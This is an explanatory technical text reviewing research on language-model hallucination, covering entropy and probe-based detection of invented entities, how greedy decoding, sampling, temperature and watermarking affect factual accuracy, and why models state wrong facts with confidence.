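Entropy summarises only a model's output. The familiarity signals that researchers found in Claude and other models suggest that a model's internal activity contains further information about whether a detail is reliable. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read this information. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

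*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well probes and entropy detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. Chat models wrote long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labeled it as supported or not. The probes learned from these labels to score each token as the model wrote it. An entity's score was the highest score among its tokens, so one uncertain token was enough to flag it. This helps when only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002".

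This test of entropy is fairer than a comparison with every other token because it compares invented entities with genuine ones. The table gives the AUROC for two open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The "adapted probe" also includes small trained changes to the model's own layers.

| Test and model | Entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, 8B | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
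| Long factual answers, 70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, 8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, 70B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers, 8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Short trivia answers, 70B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Entropy worked well on short trivia questions, even beating the linear probe for the smaller model, but it fell far behind the probe in long answers. A plausible explanation is that a trivia question allows only one answer, so uncertainty mostly means the model does not know it. In a long answer, the model also chooses which facts to mention. When it is about to name a scientist's colleague, for instance, probability may be spread over several correct names.

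The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled entities. In a separate test on Wikipedia text with planted errors, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Such mistakes probably lower every method's scores. They may also favour the probes slightly, because a probe trained on these labels can learn to reproduce the labelling system's mistakes, while entropy involves no training.

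A probe can often detect invented facts in text that its model did not write. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe attached to one model to score text written by another, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe scored its own model's text. The probes may therefore not be measuring the writing model's own uncertainty. Entropy at the original step contains much less information about whether a fact is invented, perhaps because it describes only the choice of the next token.

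Other work finds useful signals beyond entropy. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) trained a classifier to detect objects that an image description mentions but the image does not contain. The classifier combined entropy with measures such as the object's position in the text and the model's attention to the image, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.92. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a signal from a model's middle or later processing that is near zero at function words and rises at names, numbers and answers. Among those factual tokens, the signal is lower on average when the token is hallucinated. Entropy is poor at separating the start of a false detail from the start of other details, and such a signal could help.

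### What high and low entropy imply

A warning is more useful if it catches more invented details and flags fewer true ones. Obeso and colleagues also report the share of invented entities each method catches when it is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model's long factual answers, entropy catches 30% and the adapted probe catches 72%.

Suppose a long text contains 1,000 entities, of which 200 are invented. At that setting, entropy flags about 60 of the inventions and 80 genuine entities, so more than half of its warnings are false alarms and it misses about 140 inventions. The adapted probe flags about 145 inventions and the same 80 genuine entities, but Obeso and colleagues still consider it too unreliable for practical use. When they made a model abstain whenever a probe's score was too high, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated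 about half of the correct answers.

High entropy therefore predicts invention poorly for individual details in long text, but better for complete responses that have gone wrong throughout. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports on 2,000 responses from a system that looks up documents before answering. Of the responses with combined entropy above 1.8, 72% contained hallucinations. Of those below 0.6, graders judged 94% to be grounded in fact. But in 67 of 100 high-entropy failures that the researchers inspected, the system had retrieved a passage on the right subject that contradicted the facts. High entropy in such a system often indicates a bad source, so it is weaker evidence about what the model itself has learned.

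The reverse rule, that an invented fact produces high entropy, also fails often. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared the token entropies of hallucinated and faithful answers across ten models and eight sets of questions. The distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations, but the typical difference was only 0.19 standard deviations. If both distributions were bell-shaped, a random token from a hallucinated answer would have higher entropy than one from a faithful answer only about 55% of the time. Averaging entropy over an answer helped somewhat, giving an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.78 for Llama-3-8B and 0.60 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the questions.

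Villani and colleagues point out that entropy-based tests cannot detect an invented fact to which the model gives a high probability, for example because it learned a false statement from its training text. Low entropy is therefore good evidence that the model has settled on an answer, but weaker evidence that the answer is true.

Entropy is most informative for short questions that have one right answer and require knowledge more than reasoning. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) likewise found that entropy predicts errors much better when a question needs little or no reasoning. Even on these questions, model size may matter, though a comparison of two models can't establish a trend. At a 10% false-alarm rate on trivia questions, entropy detected 86% of the wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 55% of those from the 70-billion-parameter one.

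It is hard to check whether the pattern continues in the newest chat models because many of their developers do not release token probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* could therefore test GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 only with methods that do not use these probabilities. Those methods became less accurate when questions were ambiguous or had several right answers.

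## Random sampling against always taking the likeliest token

When a language model is uncertain about a name or date, greedy decoding should in theory be more accurate than sampling. How much more accurate depends on how the model spreads its probability across the possible tokens. Experiments on older models partly confirm this, but in recent models the difference is usually small.

### Accuracy at a single uncertain step

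Suppose a question has one right answer, every candidate answer is a single token, and the model is calibrated, so that a candidate with probability $p$ is right in a fraction $p$ of such cases. Greedy decoding is then right as often as its top candidate is. Sampling picks candidate $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that candidate is right with probability $p_i$, so the two multiply:

$$\text{greedy}=\max_i p_i,\qquad \text{sampling}=\sum_i p_i^2$$

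With four candidates at probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, greedy decoding is right 40% of the time. Sampling is right 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 30% of the time. With temperature or top-p, the first factor in each product becomes the adjusted probability of picking that candidate.

| Rule | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 40% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 36% |
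| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 33% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 32% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 30% |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 28% |

Under these assumptions, sampling is never more accurate than greedy decoding, because $\sum p_i^2$ is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest one. If the top candidate has probability $m$, sampling is right at least $m^2$ of the time, so it loses at most $m-m^2$ in accuracy, which is never more than 0.25. The loss comes close to 25 percentage points when the top candidate has half the probability and many unlikely candidates share the rest. When the top candidate has probability 0.95, the loss is under 5 points.

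If a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten birth years, random sampling and greedy decoding are both right 10% of the time. Greedy decoding cannot supply a fact the model lacks. It only makes the model give the same wrong year each time. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, presents the same view without testing it, and leaves temperature out of its methods for reducing hallucination.

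A model that can abstain is a partial exception. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.3 and each of ten years 0.07, with one of them correct, greedy decoding always abstains, while sampling names a wrong year 63% of the time. But if one year has 0.4 and "I don't know" has 0.35, greedy decoding never abstains. So greedy decoding can remove all of a model's guesses on a question or all of its abstentions, depending on whether the most likely single answer is an abstention or a guess.

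Greedy decoding is more accurate than sampling as long as its top candidate is right more often than the candidates sampling would pick instead. This can be true even if the model is badly overconfident, but not on questions where it gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Overconfidence does shrink the difference. If a model gives a probability of 0.95 to answers that are right only 60% of the time, sampling picks the same answer as greedy decoding in 95% of cases. Post-training can make a model less well calibrated, so the difference may well be smaller for chat models than for base models.

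The formula also covers a single choice, so it is only a rough guide for long text. When an answer takes several tokens, the most likely first token may not begin the most likely answer. In a long text, the decoding rule also affects which facts appear, so the two rules lead to different claims as well as different answers to the same question.

### Open-ended text from older base models

The best-known experiment in favour of greedy decoding is in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, by Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022). They gave base models a sentence to continue, such as a statement about the symptoms of lung cancer, and compared the continuation with the Wikipedia article on the subject. Their main measure was the share of named entities (people, places, dates and similar details) in the continuation that did not appear in the article. The models had between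 126 million and 530 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. The table gives the results for true prompts.

| Parameters | Entity errors, top-p 0.9 | Entity errors, greedy | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 59.1% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 15.9% |

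Greedy decoding had fewer entity errors at every size, and the gap narrowed only from 15 points in the smallest model to 12 in the largest. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding did better than the 530-billion-parameter model with top-p. Greedy decoding also did better on a second, stricter measure. In the largest model, Wikipedia sentences supported 31.9% of the greedy continuations and 11.8% of the top-p ones.

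The drawback of greedy decoding was repetition, which affected under 1% of the top-p text. After a prompt about lung cancer, greedy decoding repeated a sentence giving the American Cancer Society's estimate of yearly diagnoses until it reached the length limit.

Repetition may also account for part of the improvement. A text stuck in a loop stops introducing new names, while a varied text moves further from the prompt and has more chances to mention something the article leaves out. This measure counts such a mention as an error even if it is true. Repetition probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since Lee and colleagues' own method, factual-nucleus sampling, kept most of it with much less repetition.

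The measure is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for factual accuracy. On 200 continuations, its correlation with the judgments of an expert annotator, one of the researchers, was −0.77. Its correlation with the majority vote of that annotator and two hired workers was weaker, at −0.46.

Lee and colleagues also examined the errors that the largest model still made under greedy decoding, where randomness could not be the cause. They describe two notable types. In the first, the model confuses similar entities. For example, it named Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. Both are Americans who write similar books. In the second, the model fabricates a fact, such as that the father of the actor Samuel Witwer is a Lutheran minister. They attribute both types to false associations between things that appear in similar contexts in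 the training text.

Reducing these errors depends more on changing the model than on changing the decoding rule. When Lee and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, with the article's title added to each sentence, its entity errors under top-p fell from 52.4% to 34.4%. That is lower than the original model's rate with greedy decoding, and the text had almost no repetition. Training on the same articles without the titles made no difference, so adding the titles mattered more than the extra training.

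### Mixed results from early chat models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found no such consistent advantage in chat models. They built HaluEval 2.0, a set of questions in five subject areas, and used GPT-4 to split each answer into factual statements and judge whether each was true. GPT-4's judgments matched human annotators' judgments in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on the subject.

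The table lists two rates. The first, the macro rate, is the share of answers that contain at least one false statement. The second, the micro rate, is the share of statements within an answer that are false, averaged over all answers. Top-p sampling used $p=0.5$, top-k sampling used $k=20$, and beam search used a width of five.

| Model and rule | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open domain |
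|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, greedy | 69.1 / 26.7 | 69.4 / 24.6 | 49.3 / 14.1 | 71.5 / 27.7 | 77.4 / 33.2 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, top-p | 79.7 / 34.5 | 63.4 / 21.3 | 50.2 / 15.1 | 61.5 / 25.5 | 74.9 / 30.7 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, top-k | 76.3 / 34.0 | 59.4 / 19.8 | 50.2 / 15.8 | 64.0 / 27.2 | 72.3 / 31.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, beam search | 73.1 / 32.5 | 59.5 / 21.1 | 47.0 / 14.6 | 63.4 / 25.2 | 73.8 / 29.2 |
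| ChatGPT, greedy | 48.8 / 14.0 | 46.8 / 13.6 | 24.1 / 6.4 | 53.4 / 17.2 | 59.8 / 17.9 |
| ChatGPT, top-p | 49.5 / 14.6 | 44.2 / 13.2 | 24.6 / 7.0 | 47.2 / 15.6 | 59.9 / 19.1 |

With Llama 2-Chat, greedy decoding's macro hallucination rate was about ten points lower than top-p sampling's in biomedicine, but ten points higher in education and six points higher in finance. Li and colleagues conclude that random methods cause more hallucination in professional subjects, while greedy decoding causes more in open-ended ones.

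Li and colleagues class finance as open-ended because they reserve the professional label for biomedicine and science, where experts wrote the questions. The finance result fits their pattern under this classification, but it would be an exception if finance were classed as professional, which would seem natural. Who wrote a question is also a poor guide to how many answers it has. One of their finance questions asks how long individuals in the US must keep their records, and fixed rules determine the answer. Their open-domain questions come from HotpotQA, a collection of questions about facts in Wikipedia, and many of those have a single right answer.

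It is also unclear why greedy decoding would add errors to open-ended answers. If many answers are acceptable, sampling a less likely one need not add errors, which would explain a tie. For greedy decoding to do worse, the model's likeliest statements would have to be false more often than its less likely ones. This could happen where a misconception is common, but the study does not test for it.

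Another experiment in the study casts doubt on the explanation. Li and colleagues varied $p$ from 0.2 to 1.0 and found that hallucination hardly changed in the open-ended subjects. Top-p at 0.2 is nearly the same as greedy decoding, since it takes the top token whenever its probability is at least 0.2. If greedy decoding were much worse in education, the hallucination rate there should have risen as $p$ approached 0.2. In biomedicine and science, the rate went up and down as $p$ increased, but it should have climbed if randomness steadily made hallucination worse.

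Some of the gaps may be noise. The decoding experiments used about 200 questions per subject, so chance alone could produce a macro gap of around nine points if the answers under two rules are treated as independent. The gaps in biomedicine and education are only slightly larger than that, and the one in finance is smaller. The education gap also shrinks to about two points when measured by the micro rate. That would happen if greedy decoding spread a similar proportion of false statements over more answers, or if its answers were longer and had more chances to include one.

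The results also depend on the choice of questions, because Li and colleagues kept those on which three ChatGPT answers differed most. A model whose answers vary that much has probably spread its probability widely, and if the distribution is flat enough, random sampling and greedy decoding are equally inaccurate. The results are reasonable evidence that greedy decoding doesn't always help on hard questions, but weak evidence that it does harm in particular subjects.

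### Watermarks and answers that are in the source

Greedy decoding should help most when the model has good evidence for the right token, as in the dialogue study by Dziri and colleagues. A recent study of watermarking provides related evidence, because it changed how tokens were chosen while keeping the answer visible to the model.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a program recognise AI-written text. KGW, a common method, creates it by raising the scores of a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary at each step. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking methods on 1,000 questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. They counted the answers that the watermark changed from right to wrong and subtracted those it changed from wrong to right.

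All six watermarking methods reduced accuracy. When the watermark was strong enough for a detector to catch 90% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones, KGW lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 12.9 points. The losses from the other methods ranged from 2.7 points, for one modelled on Google's SynthID, to 15.0. With weaker watermarks, which the detector caught only half the time, no method lowered accuracy by more than 2.3 points. Results were similar for two other open-weight models.

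Ye and colleagues then separated two ways a watermark can cause an error. It can replace the right name or number directly, or it can change earlier words so that the model relies less on the passage. To measure the first, they switched off the watermark's effect on tokens for names, dates, numbers and other factual details in the passage. The loss from KGW fell from 12.9 points to 2.4, so most of it came from the watermark changing those tokens directly.

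The remaining errors became more common later in the text. Ye and colleagues also found that watermarked text reduced the model's attention to the relevant part of the passage, even when the watermark left the factual token alone. When they increased that attention as well, the loss fell to 0.9 points. Seemingly harmless choices, such as which synonym to use, may therefore affect the accuracy of a date several sentences later. This is one reason a formula for a single step is not enough for long answers.

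A strong watermark disrupts decoding much more than ordinary sampling does. KGW raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, from 1.45 to 12.98. The 12.9-point loss is therefore not an estimate of the loss from sampling at a normal temperature.

The results for the gentler methods are harder to interpret. Gumbel-Max, which lowered the score by 3.7 points, uses a secret key to pick tokens but is designed to leave each token's overall probability unchanged. Ye and colleagues point out that it can still change individual choices. But if the unmarked text comes from the same distribution, these changes should, on average, correct as many answers as they spoil. A net loss suggests that something else differed, perhaps because making the watermark easier to detect also made the text more random.

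### Temperature in recent models

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) test most directly how temperature affects recent models' recall of facts from memory. Their 1,094 questions concern obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. An answer fails if it includes neither of the documented versions or endorses a wrong one. They ran four open-weight models at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and temperature 1, keeping all other settings the same.

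| Model | Failed answers, temperature 0 | Failed answers, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Greedy decoding reduced the failure rate by half a percentage point on average, which could well be chance. The share of answers that gave every documented version changed by less than half a point in each model. The choice of model mattered far more. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% with 2 billion parameters to 9% with 397 billion.

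The failures include admissions of ignorance as well as invented facts, because Pan and colleagues told the models to say when they did not know, and those answers also count as failures. A shift between guessing and abstaining could therefore go unnoticed in the totals. The totals also don't show why temperature made so little difference. The models may have been confident enough that sampling nearly always picked the top answer, or uncertain enough that neither method had much chance of being right. Each explanation could hold for different questions.

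Older and smaller models may be more sensitive to temperature. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer from a supplied text, at four temperatures from 0 to 1. For most models, similarity to the reference answers varied by only 0.01 or 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, a small model from 2023, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47 as the temperature rose to 1.

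*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as temperature rose in every model and dataset it covers, and that some small models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the paper tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly, so accuracy could do little except fall.

The four-candidate example shows how large this effect can be. On all questions of that type, greedy decoding is right 40% of the time and sampling 30%. If researchers keep only the questions that greedy decoding gets right, its score rises to 100% and sampling's only to 40%. The true 10-point gap then looks like a 60-point gap. The study shows that a high temperature can make a model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right, but it can't show how often the same randomness would have corrected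 an answer that the model first got wrong.

Roig (2026) makes the opposite claim in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, based on a much larger study of 35 open-weight models, done for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. A program generated the documents from a database, so every right answer was known in advance. Some questions were about people or things the documents never mention, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. Roig ran each model eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

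Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, overall accuracy was highest at temperature 0 in 60% of cases, but fabrication was lowest at a higher temperature in 53%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because it rests on comparing three temperatures with one. If all four were equally good and equally noisy, temperature 0 would come first 25% of the time, but it came first 47% of the time. This isn't clear evidence for temperature 0 either, because its eight runs give nearly the same answers. Averaging them removes less of the random variation, and a noisier score comes first (and last) more often. The fabrication results are compatible with temperature having no effect.

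The effects of temperature were small. For the shortest documents, the gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was typically about 2 points, compared with over 70 points between the best and worst models. One model's fabrication rate at temperature 0 was 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware, and many of the differences between temperatures were no bigger than this 2.4-point gap. Greedy decoding is deterministic in principle, but tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes first.

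Roig found one clear drawback of greedy decoding, which Lee and colleagues had also found four years earlier. With very long documents, some models repeated themselves endlessly, and this nearly always happened most often at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B with documents of 128,000 tokens, it happened in 14.1% of answers at temperature 0 and 2.1% at temperature 1. For the newer GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%.

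In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), the commercial model GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents without any safeguards. An automatic checker found an average of 2.48 errors per document at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The number of errors varied so much between documents that this difference means little, and at most one error at each temperature was an outright fabrication.

The recent studies give little reason to expect that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 will noticeably reduce invented facts in a capable model. They provide less evidence about temperatures above 1, because none of the studies that state a range tested them. They rely mostly on open-weight models, because the companies behind the leading chat models increasingly prevent outsiders from running the comparison.

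### Settings that hosted models still allow

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its decoding rule. Users of a hosted model can change only what the company allows through its API, and companies now allow fewer changes than they used to.

Anthropic's models show the change most clearly. Anthropic's 2025 instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 let developers set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Temperature, top-p and top-k no longer have any effect in Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer sets a non-default temperature or top-p, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program for connecting to different models.

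OpenAI's rule depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. GPT-5-nano supports only a temperature of 1, according to an error message that a user posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept other values only when the developer turns reasoning off. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user's table of supported settings lists no sampling controls for most of OpenAI's reasoning models.

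A developer who wants greedy decoding from one of these models may therefore have to give up reasoning. That would probably reduce factual accuracy, since Pan and colleagues found that reasoning improved recall of obscure facts, while temperature made almost no difference.

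## Why the invented detail is stated with confidence

The sentence "The architect was born in 1923" looks the same whether the model gave "1923" a probability of 0.99 or 0.10. Any decoding rule, random or greedy, adds one token to the text and discards the other candidates, so the reader can't see that nine other years were equally likely. Word order also makes hedging harder, because the model has already written "was born in" by the time it reaches the year, and a phrase such as "sources disagree about" would have had to come earlier.

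At the next step, "1923" is part of the context, just as the user's question is. If the model then gives the architect's age at a competition in 1950, it will probably say 26 or 27, even if the architect was really 40. The text doesn't show that the model was uncertain about the year, though traces of that uncertainty may survive in its internal activity.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how quickly uncertainty disappears in long answers from Qwen3, a family of open-weight chat models. Entropy jumped at the start of the first unsupported claim and fell halfway back within one token. A larger model scored the same text, and the difference between its probabilities and the smaller model's took three to five tokens to halve. So the smaller model's entropy was already returning to normal while its probabilities still differed from those of a better-informed model.

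Sometimes the model gives the wrong token a high probability, so a confidently worded error doesn't always come from an uncertain step. When the probability is spread across several tokens, the right answer may have a large share of it or almost none.

### How much probability the right answer had

To find out, Yeom and colleagues added up the probability of every token that could begin the right answer. They call such a group of wordings a concept, and the total is the probability mass on the concept:

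$$P_{\text{mass}}(c)=\sum_{v\in S_c}P(v)$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of tokens that begin an accepted wording of answer $c$. The researchers built it from the accepted answers that come with the questions, adding variants in capitalisation and spacing. The measure requires knowing the right answer, so it can be used to study errors but not to detect them when the model is in use.

In the Saint Basil's Cathedral example, the three right openings have a total probability of 0.490, compared with 0.312 for the wrong opening, "Mos". Greedy decoding still picks "Mos" because it compares single tokens, and the likeliest right one, "Saint", has a probability of only 0.244. (The paper's total for the right openings is 0.501, presumably because it includes rarer spellings.)

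The rule that greedy decoding is at least as accurate as sampling does not hold here, because it assumes one token per answer. Suppose the model is calibrated about answers, so that an answer with a total probability of 0.50 is right half the time. In cases like this one, greedy decoding would be right 31% of the time, sampling at least 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.31 × 0.31 = 35% of the time, and picking the most likely answer 50% of the time. A lower temperature removes sampling's advantage. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling, the three right openings together fall slightly behind "Mos".

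Yeom and colleagues ran 18 Qwen and Llama models with greedy decoding on 3,000 short factual questions each. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been post-trained to follow instructions. The researchers call a wrong answer a "commitment failure" if the right concept had a probability of at least 0.2. The table shows how common these failures were in the instruction-tuned models. The last column counts only those in which the first token was wrong, as with "Mos".

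| Model | Wrong answers | At least 0.2 on the right concept | Of all wrong answers, first token also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2,671 | 17% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,262 | 26% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,054 | 28% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
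| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The rate of commitment failures rises with model size in both families. The number of these failures also rose among the Llama models, from 401 to 780, so the rate isn't rising only because larger models make fewer errors of other kinds. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often make errors on things they know.

That conclusion is too strong, mainly because in roughly 80% of commitment failures the model wrote a first token that could begin the right answer and went wrong later. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is Adam Smith and the model replies "Adam Levine". The probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, but it may have been for Adam Levine from the start. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish these cases. Even "The" can count towards a correct answer, since many accepted names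 begin with it.

Grading may add to the problem. An answer counted as wrong if it didn't match a listed wording, so a correct answer phrased differently would also be marked wrong, often despite having an acceptable first token. Strict matching may help explain why Llama 3.1 70B scored only 45%. The grading also makes another example puzzling. The model replies "George Washington Carver" where the answer is George Washington, but a search for the accepted answer within that reply would find it.

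Even a perfectly calibrated model would produce many commitment failures. If a question has four candidate answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, greedy decoding picks the first and is wrong 60% of the time. The right answer is the second candidate 30% of the time and the third 20% of the time, so five-sixths of the errors are commitment failures, although the model made the best available choice every time. With ten equally likely birth years, none of the errors are commitment failures, because no year has a probability as high as 0.2. Larger models presumably narrow more questions down to a few candidates, which alone would raise the rate of commitment failures.

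The threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary but matters less. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the rate for Llama 3.1 70B from 54% to 37%, and the rate still rises with model size at every setting.

### Split answers and dominant wrong answers

Cases where the first token was wrong are easier to interpret. Yeom and colleagues distinguish two ways they arise. In fragmentation, as with the cathedral, the right answer has the highest total probability, but that probability is spread across several openings. In the other case, a single wrong token has more probability than all the right openings combined, so adding up their probabilities wouldn't help.

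Two ratios separate these cases:

$$D_2=\frac{\text{probability of the likeliest right opening}}{P_{\text{mass}}(c)},\qquad D_3=\frac{\text{probability of the wrong token}}{P_{\text{mass}}(c)}$$

For the cathedral, $D_2$ is 0.244 / 0.501 = 0.49 and $D_3$ is 0.312 / 0.501 = 0.62. A $D_3$ below 1 means that the decoding rule would have chosen the right answer if it had compared whole concepts.

Such cases are in the minority. The median $D_3$ was above 1 in all nine instruction-tuned models, rising from 1.13 in the smallest to 1.45 in Llama 3.1 70B and 1.65 in Qwen2.5 72B. In those last two, the median $D_2$ was at least 0.99, so the right answer usually had nearly all its probability on one token and there was little to combine. Merging different forms of the same token before picking the likeliest corrected 2.4% of the wrong first tokens in Llama 3.1 70B (about four answers) and 1.8% in Qwen2.5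 72B (about two). In the base versions of these models, it corrected 5.7% and 6.7%.

The paper's main text gives fragmentation more weight than this. It compares wrong first tokens with correct answers in Qwen3.5 9B, using cases where the right concept had a probability of at least 0.2. The most likely correct opening averaged 0.26 when the model was wrong and 0.78 when it was right. The researchers attribute the gap to how the model divided a similar total probability among the correct openings. However, an appendix reports that the totals were about 0.26 and 0.79. The right answer usually lost because its total probability was lower.

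The probability of the wrong token is the most useful result for explaining this confidence. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, it averaged 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters and 0.57 at 72 billion. In the Llama models, it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. In base models, it stayed close to 0.30 at every size. Post-training therefore seems to make large models assign more probability to one answer, including when that answer is wrong. This fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training.

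The comparison with base models is weakest for the smaller Qwen models, which often wrote a line break before answering and provided only 9 to 62 usable errors each. The Llama models and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen pair are better evidence. The rate of commitment failures also rose in the Llama base models, from 18% to 40%, so instruction tuning doesn't explain the rise.

The models' confidence extends past the first token. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, about four in five of the answers that went wrong after the first token matched an accepted answer for their first two tokens. Entropy at the second token of these answers averaged only 0.05 in one model and 0.10 in the other.

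All these results come from greedy decoding and answers of one to three tokens, so they don't show how often sampling would have produced the right answer, or what happens in long text. Commitment failures are also a minority of the errors. Every model assigned the right concept a probability below 0.2 in more than half of its wrong answers, and where that probability was close to zero, no decoding rule was likely to produce the right answer.

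### Errors about facts the model has learned

A model can also assign a very high probability to a wrong answer even though it has given the right one before. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then placed a harmless passage before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, which contains a few deliberate misspellings, two students are taking a test.

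By the paper's counts, the added passage turned about 2% to 20% of the known answers into wrong ones, depending on the model and the questions. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain under these thresholds.

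Instruction tuning was again associated with more confidence in wrong answers. In one test, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability above 0.9. The instruction-tuned version had correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's request for help, it named J. K. Rowling with a probability of 0.99.

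Some of the other examples are less convincing. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, a Gemma model switched from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, and the researchers counted this as an error. Lockhart played her in the 1960s series and Parker in the 2018 remake, so both answers are right. Another model answered "species richness" instead of "biodiversity" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, which is arguably the better answer. Ambiguous questions like these probably inflate the share of confident errors. But the phenomenon is unlikely to be pure noise, because confident errors under one passage recurred under the other more often than chance would predict.

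Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied a broader version of the problem, in which a model has stored a fact but can't produce it when asked. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model, without the passage, answered each of four questions about it correctly in more than half of its gradable responses. Two questions followed the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

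GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but such models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% even when they reasoned first. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited pages. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages.

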